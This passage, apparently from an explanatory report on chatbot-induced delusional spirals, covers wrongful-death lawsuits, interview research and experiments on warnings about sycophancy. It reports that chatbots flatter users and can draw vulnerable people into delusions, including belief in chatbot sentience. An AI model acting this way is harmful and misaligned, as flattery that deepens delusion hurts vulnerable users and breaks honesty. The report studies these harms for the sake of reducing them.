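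Lawsuits could lead companies to add warnings or redesign their chatbots. In the United States, someone who sues over a dangerous product can argue that its design was unsafe or that the company failed to warn people. A company that lost on failure to warn might only have to add a label, while losing on unsafe design would put pressure on it to redesign the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues counted five wrongful-death suits by February 2026. The family of Adam Raine, who died in 2025 at 16, has sued, and so has Megan Garcia, whose case against the maker of Character.AI went to a federal court in Florida. Jacob Irwin sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *Lost in Delusion* cites court papers from the Garcia and Irwin cases and notes that no court had ruled on the allegations in them.

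### The case for telling people anyway

Disclosure has advantages that none of the product changes share. It costs almost nothing, raises no false alarms, does not require anyone to read private messages, and does not make the chatbot less likely to accept a good correction. It also respects the choice of adults who know that a chatbot flatters them and enjoy talking to it.

*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who had been through such spirals. Many had started with practical tasks and moved gradually to emotional support or grand theories, and several came to see the chatbot as sentient. The researchers recommend special help for vulnerable people together with measures for everyone. A poster by Yang and colleagues suggests that a measure for everyone could be as simple as a message about how AI works. Some people who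 have been through spirals might have welcomed such a message. It would reach people while they were still using the chatbot for tasks like spreadsheets, when their judgement was intact, and it would also reach their relatives.

A warning could help without changing users' beliefs if it made them return less often. In the experiment on quarrels, warnings about sycophancy slightly reduced people's wish to return to the chatbot but barely changed their conclusions about the quarrel. A spiral takes many exchanges, so fewer visits would give it less time to develop. But participants only reported how inclined they felt to return, and a lonely person may return anyway. Companies could test whether the warning reduces visits by showing it to a random half of their users and counting how often each half returned, including late at night.
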